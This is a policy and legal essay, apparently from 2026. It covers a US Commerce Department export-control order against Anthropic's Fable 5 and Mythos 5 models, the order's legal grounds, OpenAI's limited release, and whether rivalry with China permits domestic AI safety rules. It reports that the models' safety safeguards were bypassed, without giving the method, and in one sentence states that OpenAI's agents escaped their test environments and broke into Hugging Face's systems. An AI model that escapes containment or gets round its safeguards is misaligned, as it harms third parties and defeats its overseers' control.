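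Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models within hours. Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day.

### How the order ended

Lutnick partly relaxed the order in a second letter on June 26, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

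| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The public | Selected cybersecurity partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | Approved organizations, as Anthropic restored their access |
| From July 1 | The public | A set of US organizations, with wider access under discussion |

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported bypass in more than 99 percent of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

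Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to test future models that advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to notify officials of serious new bypasses. It promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to help develop a voluntary industry standard. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

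The chip rules had never led a lab to change a model or promise pre-release testing. In an August letter, five senators asked the administration what legal authority it had for model changes that a company makes under threat of an export control (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

### How dangerous was the bypass?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's account, as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a bypass that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that when Anthropic refused, the government used export controls as a last resort. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the decision came from the government's evaluation of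 the risks of spreading the model.

Anthropic disagreed about the danger. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government and others before release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch.

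Anthropic later tested whether eight other models could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report, a demonstration of how to exploit one vulnerability. All eight could, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If the tests are right, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese military intelligence would not have denied it that ability. These were Anthropic's own tests, but the government did not publish an evaluation to compare them with.

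The government had a better argument in the possibility that someone who had found a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards would find a wider one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities. But officials could say the same of any powerful model with imperfect safeguards, and Anthropic said that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by frontier labs. The bypass also does not explain the restriction on Mythos 5, whose users already had a version with fewer safeguards.

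Anthropic and the administration had already clashed earlier in 2026, when the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. This raises the suspicion of retaliation, but the quick settlement and the limits officials sought on an OpenAI model two weeks later suggest that the government was also worried about the technology.

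### Two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), lets the Bureau of Industry and Security control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It expressly allows interim controls by letter. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power.

The power covers only technology that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Commerce whether it had followed this process. Kessler later said that the is-informed letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because such letters do not require the agencies' formal approval. That does not answer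 the members' question, because section 4817 requires the process for identifying the technology, whether BIS then controls it by letter or by a published rule.

Section 4817, which Lutnick cited, also excludes whatever section 1702(b) of the same title protects, including "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this protection as a limit on emergency sanctions that the export regulations lack, but Congress included it in section 4817. If a model or its answers count as informational materials, this ground fails.

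The second ground, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), concerns foreign military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets BIS require a license if it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the intelligence arm of the armed forces in China, Russia or certain other countries. The best argument for a worldwide restriction is that a Russian military intelligence officer could open an account from almost anywhere under a false name.

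However, the order applied to every foreigner, including a Canadian programmer at a US company, whether or not they had any link with military intelligence. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give the concern some factual support, but finds no precedent for using this provision against all foreign persons. BIS reviews license applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic's realistic option was to get the order changed.

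Both grounds have a further condition, which is that somebody must export, re-export or transfer an item that the EAR covers.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

When a customer in Toronto sends a question to a model in Texas, only the answer leaves the United States. Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.13, exports include actual shipments or transmissions out of the United States and deemed exports, which require a "release" of technology or source code.

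The main legal dispute is about the word "release". Under *§ 734.15 Release*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares either in speech or writing. A Fable 5 user sees none of the model's weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard essay adds that BIS said in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

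BIS's long-standing view that remote use of software is not an export also helps Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown, companies widely relied on three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that expressed this view, and all three were still on the BIS website when the order was issued.

The Harvard essay compares model access to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. People can read source code but usually cannot make sense of object code. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it. Someone who uses Fable 5 does not even get a copy of the program. The comparison is less useful for customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still a transmission. Anthropic's best argument for those customers is that the model never leaves the country.

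The government could reply that a rival developer can take a model's abilities without a copy of it, by collecting a huge number of its answers and training another model on them (distillation). Anthropic has often complained that Chinese labs do this. The Harvard essay answers that sharing object code does not count as a release just because someone could laboriously extract information from it, so giving access to a model should not count as one either. Distillation is also a better reason to limit mass querying than to stop a Canadian from asking one question.

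#### Answers and weights

Rozenshtein suggests that Fable 5's answers might be the export. The EAR's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 sent someone abroad the key design details of a controlled hacking tool, the answer could be controlled technology, and it would certainly have crossed the border. This theory is the government's most promising one for ordinary users.

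But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled items they could help build. Most of the models' answers, such as a recipe or a corrected spreadsheet, contain no controlled technology. To justify a total ban, the government would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on the same disputed facts as the argument about the bypass.

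The case for control is strongest for model weights, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Giving someone access to the weights probably counts as a release. But customers never receive them, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including people it needed to repair the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, estimate that as much as 70 percent of the technical staff at leading labs is foreign-born. That figure includes any who have become citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

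#### What Congress and the courts did

Congress was already considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate version was still pending in late June, when FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Critics of the order argued that Congress would not need the bill if BIS already had the power to control remote access.

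This is useful evidence but not proof, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. The Senate bill might not have settled the Anthropic dispute anyway. It covered only rented computing infrastructure, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank brief. That description fits a company renting chips to train a model better than it fits a person typing questions into a chatbot.

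Legion LegalTech, a US customer of Anthropic, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to cancel the order. The company had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. It claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also cited the exemption for informational materials.

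Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so the government never had to defend its reading of "export" through to a final judgment. Under the published rules, that reading looks weak for ordinary use of a model, but stronger for access to weights and for particular dangerous answers.

### Whom the order bound

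The order was addressed to Anthropic, but its stated targets were foreign military intelligence services. The burden fell on Anthropic and the users of both models, many of them American. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

The order probably helped competing developers, some of them Chinese. The Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promised access without borders. It must have trained the model earlier, so the order can only have helped with the timing and the sales pitch. Japan's Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". The five senators wrote that the share price of one Chinese lab on the Entity List roughly doubled after the suspension.

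Officials were at least partly trying to change what a US lab released at home, although the order's wording was aimed abroad. Under the letter, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had a perfect way to check nationality. But by Sacks's account, officials had first asked the company to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it altogether. They also ended the order after a change to the safeguards that applied to American users too, although Anthropic had not announced any new way to identify foreigners.

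The order on Mythos 5 also affected US users, though its wording did not require this. Under the order, an American hospital with no foreign staff needed no license to use the model. But after Anthropic shut the model down, US organizations regained access through a list that the government approved.

### Was it safety regulation?

The order resembled domestic safety regulation in some ways. It bound a US developer, officials issued it because they feared harm from a particular model, and they lifted it after the developer had strengthened the safeguards and the government had tested them. Users would have had much the same experience if a safety agency had recalled Fable 5 until Anthropic fixed it.

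However, a safety agency would also have had reason to worry about American criminals. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, it could have complied with the order while leaving an American hacker free to use the bypass. The order protected Americans from misuse by other Americans only because Anthropic could not separate its users this way.

Other companies also could not work out from the order what they had to do. Commerce published no standard for how serious a bypass must be and held no hearing before the order took effect. It did not apply the restriction to other models that, according to Anthropic, could do the same things. The House members asked what evidence Commerce had used and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. The senators asked for a way to appeal.

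A standard would have to allow for some failures. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can make a useful frontier model impossible to misuse, so a rule demanding perfection might leave no such models. Anthropic proposed grading each bypass by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic described the Amazon finding as minor.

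Secrecy and speed can help in an emergency. Publishing a hearing record could teach attackers how to repeat a bypass, and a consultation lasting months would come too late to stop an attack expected next week. Those are reasons to let a government act first and explain itself later, perhaps with confidential evidence and a quick appeal, but they do not justify having no standard at all. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set by law.

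The order is therefore best described as a one-off safety intervention through export law. It shows that the government was willing to interrupt an American lab's business over a model's risks, despite competition with China, but it did not create a rule that other labs could follow.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as the administration extending its restrictions to OpenAI. But OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had shown the government its plans and was starting with a limited preview "at their request", so the government requested the limited release rather than ordering it.

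The White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology policy office made the request, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

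The accounts also differ on who chose the partners. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. But Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Other press reports put the number of companies at about 20. The memo suggests that officials helped decide who got the model, even though OpenAI had agreed to the arrangement.

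The request to OpenAI was more clearly domestic than the order to Anthropic, because it limited access for Americans as well as foreigners. It was also legally weaker, because OpenAI could have refused without breaking any known rule, while Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it disobeyed.

Still, OpenAI made its decision two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models offline. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next lab cooperate with the voluntary review process that President Trump had ordered on June 2. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process.

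## The argument that rivalry yields only rules aimed abroad

By late 2026 the United States had spent four years limiting what China could buy, but it still had no AI-specific safety law for its own developers. Rivalry might explain both facts, since a government that fears falling behind has a reason to hold its rival back and a reason to leave its own companies alone. Officials and executives usually assert only parts of this explanation. In full, it runs:

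1. A government moved by rivalry adopts a binding rule only if the rule improves its position against the rival.
2. Restricting its own developers worsens that position.
3. Denying inputs, such as chips, to the rival improves it.
4. So rivalry yields only outward-pointing rules.
5. In US federal AI policy, no other motive is strong enough to produce binding rules on developers.
6. So we should not expect binding federal safety rules.

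These steps lead to a prediction about what a government will do, and someone could accept that prediction while regretting the outcome. The better-known race argument instead holds that the United States should not restrict its own developers, because China would gain if it did.

### Do governments care only about relative position?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in AI talks with China, often speaks as if the US position relative to China mattered more than anything else. In June 2026 he said that China getting ahead was the biggest risk of AI, above safety or job losses (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he added that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown the same month, saying "Whoever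 wins AI, wins" (Garekar 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

But governments also fear losses that wouldn't change which country is ahead. If a runaway AI agent shut down hospitals in both countries for a week, neither country would gain an advantage, and both governments would wish they had prevented it. Each might accept a limit on its own country's labs if the other did the same.

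Bessent's diplomacy reflects this fear. In May 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed how to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). By October the United States was planning to propose an emergency notification system for AI (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The resulting dialogue covers methods for testing advanced models before release and communication about serious incidents, but according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), it includes no commitment to slow development. The two governments have started with exchanges of information, which do little to weaken either side's position.

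The United States and China would need to trust each other to accept limits that require greater sacrifices. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September, Trump called the idea a conspiracy that benefits China. Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. Both governments may be better off with mutual limits and still fail to agree on any.

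A larger lead could also make the leading country less safe. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A government that cared about its security, and not just its rank, would have to weigh that risk against the benefits of each extra month of lead.

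### When a rule at home helps in the race

The claim that domestic restrictions weaken the United States has official backing. Trump described the previous administration's AI policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order set up a task force to challenge state laws that hinder US dominance in AI, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

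Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, gives a more detailed version of this argument. Leavy argues that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. Amodei's plan would put evaluators inside labs and require checks before each release. Leavy thinks this would slow the search for superintelligence and rule out American open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. China already leads in open models, and users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months.

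Some restrictions impose these burdens but prevent larger losses. If Chinese spies copied the weights of the best American model, they could wipe out the US lead overnight. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that American labs are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state and would probably need help. A duty to secure model weights would take engineers away from research, but it might still leave the country further ahead.

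Accidents can also slow a developer down. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Parrack counts failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release, which together delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If working more slowly had prevented these setbacks, OpenAI might have lost no time overall, but nobody knows which precautions would have worked or how long they would have taken.

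If such precautions benefit a lab overall, it should take them without a law. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, raised a similar objection to Amodei's plan. He said labs could slow down whenever they liked, since they already face heavy liability for a damaging cyberattack, and should "stop pretending" they need anyone else's permission. At least for theft, a law may still be needed, because a lab that loses its weights to a spy bears only part of the harm. The thief also catches up with every other American lab, so the lab may spend less on security than the national lead is worth.

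Graylin and Rosenwasser also dispute the premise. They argue that Washington fears regulating because it assumes China does not, when China in fact requires a security assessment and a filing before any public-facing AI service launches. More than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. This shows that a country can regulate its developers and remain competitive. But China's labs already work under China's rules whatever Congress does, so a new American rule that delayed US labs by two months would still reduce their lead by two months.

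### When denial helps the rival

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for wider export controls but no new federal AI regulation, according to PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the fullest case for denial. It argues that Chinese labs keep up by getting around the chip controls and distilling American models. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both. Besides its security argument, Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it competes with the Chinese labs.

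Denying a rival chips can also push it to find substitutes, and the evidence on Chinese buyers suggests that this has happened to some extent. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that customers have also moved to Chinese models. On OpenRouter, which routes users' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Those models are cheap and anyone can run them, so the figure is a better measure of commercial success than of technical parity.

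Anthropic replies that substitutes are not closing the hardware gap. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic also argues that clever methods cannot make up for the gap for long, because labs need chips to run the experiments that lead to those methods.

US officials have not settled which chip sales help China more than they help the United States. BIS eased its policy on the H200 while still treating China as a rival. People who agree on the aim of outcompeting China can still disagree about a particular sale.

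### The lead in months

A small model makes it easier to see which rules the argument permits. Suppose a rule costs the home side *a* months of progress and costs the rival *b* months. The lead then changes by

*b* − *a*

and a government that cares only about its lead adopts the rule if the result is positive. All the numbers below are invented. The home side starts six months ahead.

| Rule | Home cost *a* | Rival cost *b* | Change in lead | New lead |
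|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chip sales to the rival | 1 | 5 | +4 | 10 |
| Safety test with no effect on the rival | 2 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| Duty to protect model weights | 1 | 1.8 | +0.8 | 6.8 |
| Safety test that also prevents accidents | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 6.4 |
| Ban on selling AI services to allies | 2 | −1 | −3 | 3 |

The chip ban sets the home side back a month because its chip companies lose sales and the rival retaliates. The government adopts the ban because it sets the rival back much more. It rejects the first safety test because the test would set the home side back two months without slowing the rival.

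Suppose a theft would move the rival forward six months, and the security duty lowers the chance of theft from 50 to 20 percent. On average, the duty sets the rival back 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 months, more than the one month it delays the home side. If it lowered the chance only to 40 percent, it would set the rival back 0.6 months, and the government would reject it.

The second safety test also takes two months, but it lowers the chance of an accident from 40 to 10 percent. Such an accident would halt the home labs for eight months, so the test saves them 2.4 months on average. That is a net gain of 0.4 months, so a government would adopt this test purely out of rivalry.

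The last rule is aimed abroad, but it fails because the home side loses revenue and the rival gains a month by taking the home side's customers.

Rivalry therefore favors or rules out a rule according to its effect on the lead, whether the rule applies at home or abroad. It can favor some domestic rules and rule out some foreign ones. Rivalry would yield only rules aimed abroad if every domestic rule had a positive *a* and a *b* too small to offset it, but nothing in the logic guarantees that.

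The filter would still reject most safety regulation, because it counts harm to the public only if the harm delays a lab or helps the rival. It would reject a test of whether a chatbot encourages teenagers to hurt themselves, however many lives the test saved. It might accept a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons if officials expected an attack to shut the labs down for months, but not if they expected work to continue. Even a reporting duty that took each lab only one day would fail if it had no effect on China, because nothing would offset the delay.

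The model also represents the lead as a single number. Bauschard points out that one country might have the best model while the other has more robots, better cyber defenses or wider use of AI in factories. A six-month lead on a benchmark may not let the leader do anything the other country cannot stop. A government could therefore get the signs of *a* and *b* right and still misjudge whether a rule makes it safer.

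### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models how much safety competing developers would choose for themselves. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

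If the winner's AI succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. In a disaster, everyone gets 0. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The latter view is close to Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled away.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team:

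*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by dropping just below 0.2. It would then have almost a 20 percent chance of success, and it gets nothing if it loses, so it would take the gamble. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3, where the second team could not overtake it even with no precautions, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could choose 0.6, because the second team would no longer gain by undercutting it.

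This agrees with the race argument on one important point, that a developer with a small lead has little room for caution. Bauschard reports that Amodei takes a similar view of countries and thinks democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

Armstrong and colleagues disagree with the numbered argument about what the leader does with its lead. In their model, the leader uses it to be safer, because a disaster would hurt the leader too, whereas a government that cared only about relative position would keep its whole lead. The model includes neither governments nor a way to deny a rival its inputs, but we can represent a chip ban as an increase in the lead from 0.2 to 0.5. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level then rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 50 percent. In this version, a rule aimed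 abroad allows the leader to be more cautious at home.

Anthropic's paper warns that in a close race, governments might avoid safety policies "for fear of falling behind", and argues that a large lead would improve the prospects for safety talks with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would require American developers to assess risks, undergo testing and audits, and limit how fast AI improves itself. The same plan would maintain export controls. Amodei accepts that denying China chips helps, but rejects the conclusion that the United States should restrict only China.

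In the model, rivals might also want mutual limits but fail to keep them. When nobody knows anyone's capability, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level *s* = μ / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with μ and *e* both equal to 1, the safety level is 0.5 and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose total safety, each would get 0.5. But if one kept to total safety, the other could raise its payoff to about 0.54 by secretly cutting its safety level to about 0.82. An agreement on total safety would leave both teams better off, but each would need a way to check on the other.

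With five teams instead of two, the safety level falls to 0.2. American labs also race one another, though the race argument treats the United States as a single runner. If four American labs and one Chinese lab were competing, a federal rule that made the American labs act as one would leave two competitors and return the safety level to 0.5, without China's agreement. This estimate is optimistic because the model assumes that teams are equally hostile to all their rivals, and American labs probably mind losing to one another less than losing to China.

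For two teams with μ and *e* equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when nobody knows any team's capability and 67 percent when everyone knows every team's. Requiring labs to publish test results, a popular kind of safety rule, might therefore make them less careful if the results showed them how close their competitors were.

All of this assumes a single prize for whoever finishes first. Anthropic thinks the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line, and expects a continuing contest. A lab that loses a month in such a contest can make up the time later, so it has less reason to take risks.

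### The defenders' best reply

A defender of the argument can admit the exceptions and say they hardly matter. In April 2026 Bessent put the US lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. A test that delayed US developers by two months would cut a three-month lead to one month. Officials also know much more about the delay a domestic rule would cause than about its benefits. They can see engineers filling in forms, but they have to guess how many thefts or accidents the rule would prevent. A cautious official who cannot measure the benefit will reject most domestic rules, including some that would have helped.

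The defender can add that the domestic rules most likely to pass are security duties, which are really aimed at foreign spies, so rivalry would still yield only rules aimed abroad. This reply fails for a rule requiring tests to prevent accidents, which would limit only American labs. Even for security duties, it preserves little more than the wording of the claim, because American labs would still bear the burden.

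Parrack disputes the idea that the United States has so little room. Parrack thinks the advantage that matters is computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. The leading American lab may have 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally good models. Work that took the Chinese lab 12 months would then take the American lab a little over six, so the American lab could spend more than five months on safety before it fell behind.

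That estimate depends on Chinese labs doing their own research. If they can copy American results through distillation or theft, faster American research also speeds up China. The estimate also depends on the export controls. Parrack considers what would happen if the controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power and the United States could not. So the case that the United States can adopt safety rules at home without losing much ground to China relies partly on rules aimed abroad.

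The weaker claim that rivalry makes burdensome domestic safety rules unlikely is easier to defend against these objections than the claim that rivalry makes all domestic rules impossible. But the weaker claim is not enough to support the prediction that rules will only be aimed abroad, because a government might adopt a burdensome domestic safety rule for some reason other than rivalry.

### Could another motive be strong enough?

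Let *v* be the number of months of lead that a government would give up for a rule's other benefits, such as fewer deaths. The government adopts the rule if *b* − *a* + *v* is positive. If a safety test shortens the lead by two months and has no effect on the rival, the government adopts it only if *v* is greater than two. The claim that no other motive is strong enough means that *v* is too small in Washington for any such rule to pass.

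Some evidence supports this argument. Garekar found in September 2026 that congressional leaders wanted action on AI but had neither firm plans nor the will to regulate, even though public concern was rising before the midterm elections. The model review Trump ordered in June was voluntary.

However, Washington could have few safety rules for reasons that have little to do with rivalry. Trump called the labs' warnings a "hoax" and said robots were not going to take over. An official who does not believe in a danger will not give up even a month to prevent it, but might give up several after changing their mind. Sacks's main complaint about Amodei's plan was that established companies would use regulation to hold back newer ones, which would apply even if China had no AI industry. An administration may also choose rules aimed abroad because Congress has already given it the power to make them.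 Garekar writes that the government had to use export controls against Anthropic in June because it had no AI safety law to use.

The clearest evidence against the claim would be a binding federal duty that delays American labs without slowing China and that its supporters defend as protection for the public. The evidence would be stronger if officials had estimated the delay beforehand and accepted it. A duty to guard model weights would not count, because rivalry alone could explain it. Neither would a voluntary promise or a law requiring tests that every lab already runs. If a serious accident convinced officials that the danger was real and they still refused every burdensome rule because of rivalry with China, the claim would look much stronger.

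## Cases in which rivalry bound a country's own developers

Rivalry can lead a government to restrict its own scientists and companies as well as foreign ones. During its rivalry with the Soviet Union and afterwards, the US government banned private companies from making nuclear fuel, stopped inventors from publishing, pushed American software firms toward weak encryption and gave up nuclear tests above ground. Whether these cases show that rivalry can also produce domestic safety regulation depends on what each rule protected.

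### Nuclear secrets

American physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before the government asked them to. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, they agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on nuclear fission because they feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. One of those papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

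After the war, Congress made secrecy compulsory through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act created a category called restricted data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" and most information about nuclear fuel and power. Anyone who disclosed it to help a foreign country faced up to 20 years in prison, and a jury could recommend death if the person meant to injure the United States. Congress dropped the death penalty in 1969, and the maximum is now life imprisonment.

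The duty applies even to people who have never worked for the government. Information that meets the definition is "born classified", or restricted from the moment someone produces it. A physicist could make a discovery at home and have no right to keep the notes. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which the Act had set up, asked Scientific American to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s, at the commission's request, four companies gave up private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges. The government has sued only one private party for refusing to comply, The Progressive magazine, which planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979. The government won a preliminary injunction but dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere.

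Soviet spying helped produce these rules. An early draft of the Act would have left basic research unrestricted, but Congress found it hard to separate basic science from weapons technology. In early 1946, according to Quist, news of Soviet espionage in the United States and Canada strengthened the case for tight control.

Besides imposing secrecy, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all US fissionable material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and of every plant able to make enough of it for a bomb. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and had to report such inventions to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security has never constrained a frontier AI lab this much. A comparable AI law would give a federal agency ownership of every large training cluster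 and forbid companies from building their own.

The Act also imposed some safety rules, allowing the commission to supply material to a hospital or laboratory only if the recipient could meet the commission's standards for protecting health and preventing explosions. Congress kept this approach in 1954, when it let companies build power reactors under license. Safety duties were fairly easy to impose on those companies because they were entering a business that had been closed to them. American AI developers already train and release models freely, so a new safety duty would take away some of that freedom.

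### Secret inventions

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can forbid patent applicants to disclose their own inventions. The patent office screens applications and refers some to defense agencies. If an agency head decides that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must order secrecy and withhold the patent, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). An inventor who then tells anyone about the invention can lose the patent, be fined or go to prison. In peacetime each order lasts a year, but the government can keep renewing it.

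Congress had allowed invention secrecy orders during both world wars. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor 2026) explains that Congress later allowed them permanently, partly because a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the wartime orders and release the inventions. The orders were meant to keep foreign adversaries from learning about inventions useful in war, so the government has no reason to issue one for an invention that endangers only its buyers.

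Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024, including 356 new ones. Most cover inventions that the government made or paid for. Private inventors received 76 new orders in the five years to 2024, none of them in 2024.

The few private inventors affected have little protection. The current list of sensitive subjects is classified, and a 1971 version included solar generators and inflatable boats. Inventors can ask for compensation, but a House committee found in 1980 that this right was "more illusory than real". Nestor also thinks the orders may be unconstitutional prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before it happens.

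### Encryption made for export

Until the end of 1996, the State Department treated most strong encryption as a weapon, and a company needed an arms export license to sell it abroad. After that, the Commerce Department regulated it under the EAR. The government wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign messages. That aim dated from the Cold War but outlasted the Soviet Union, so rivalry with one country only partly explains it.

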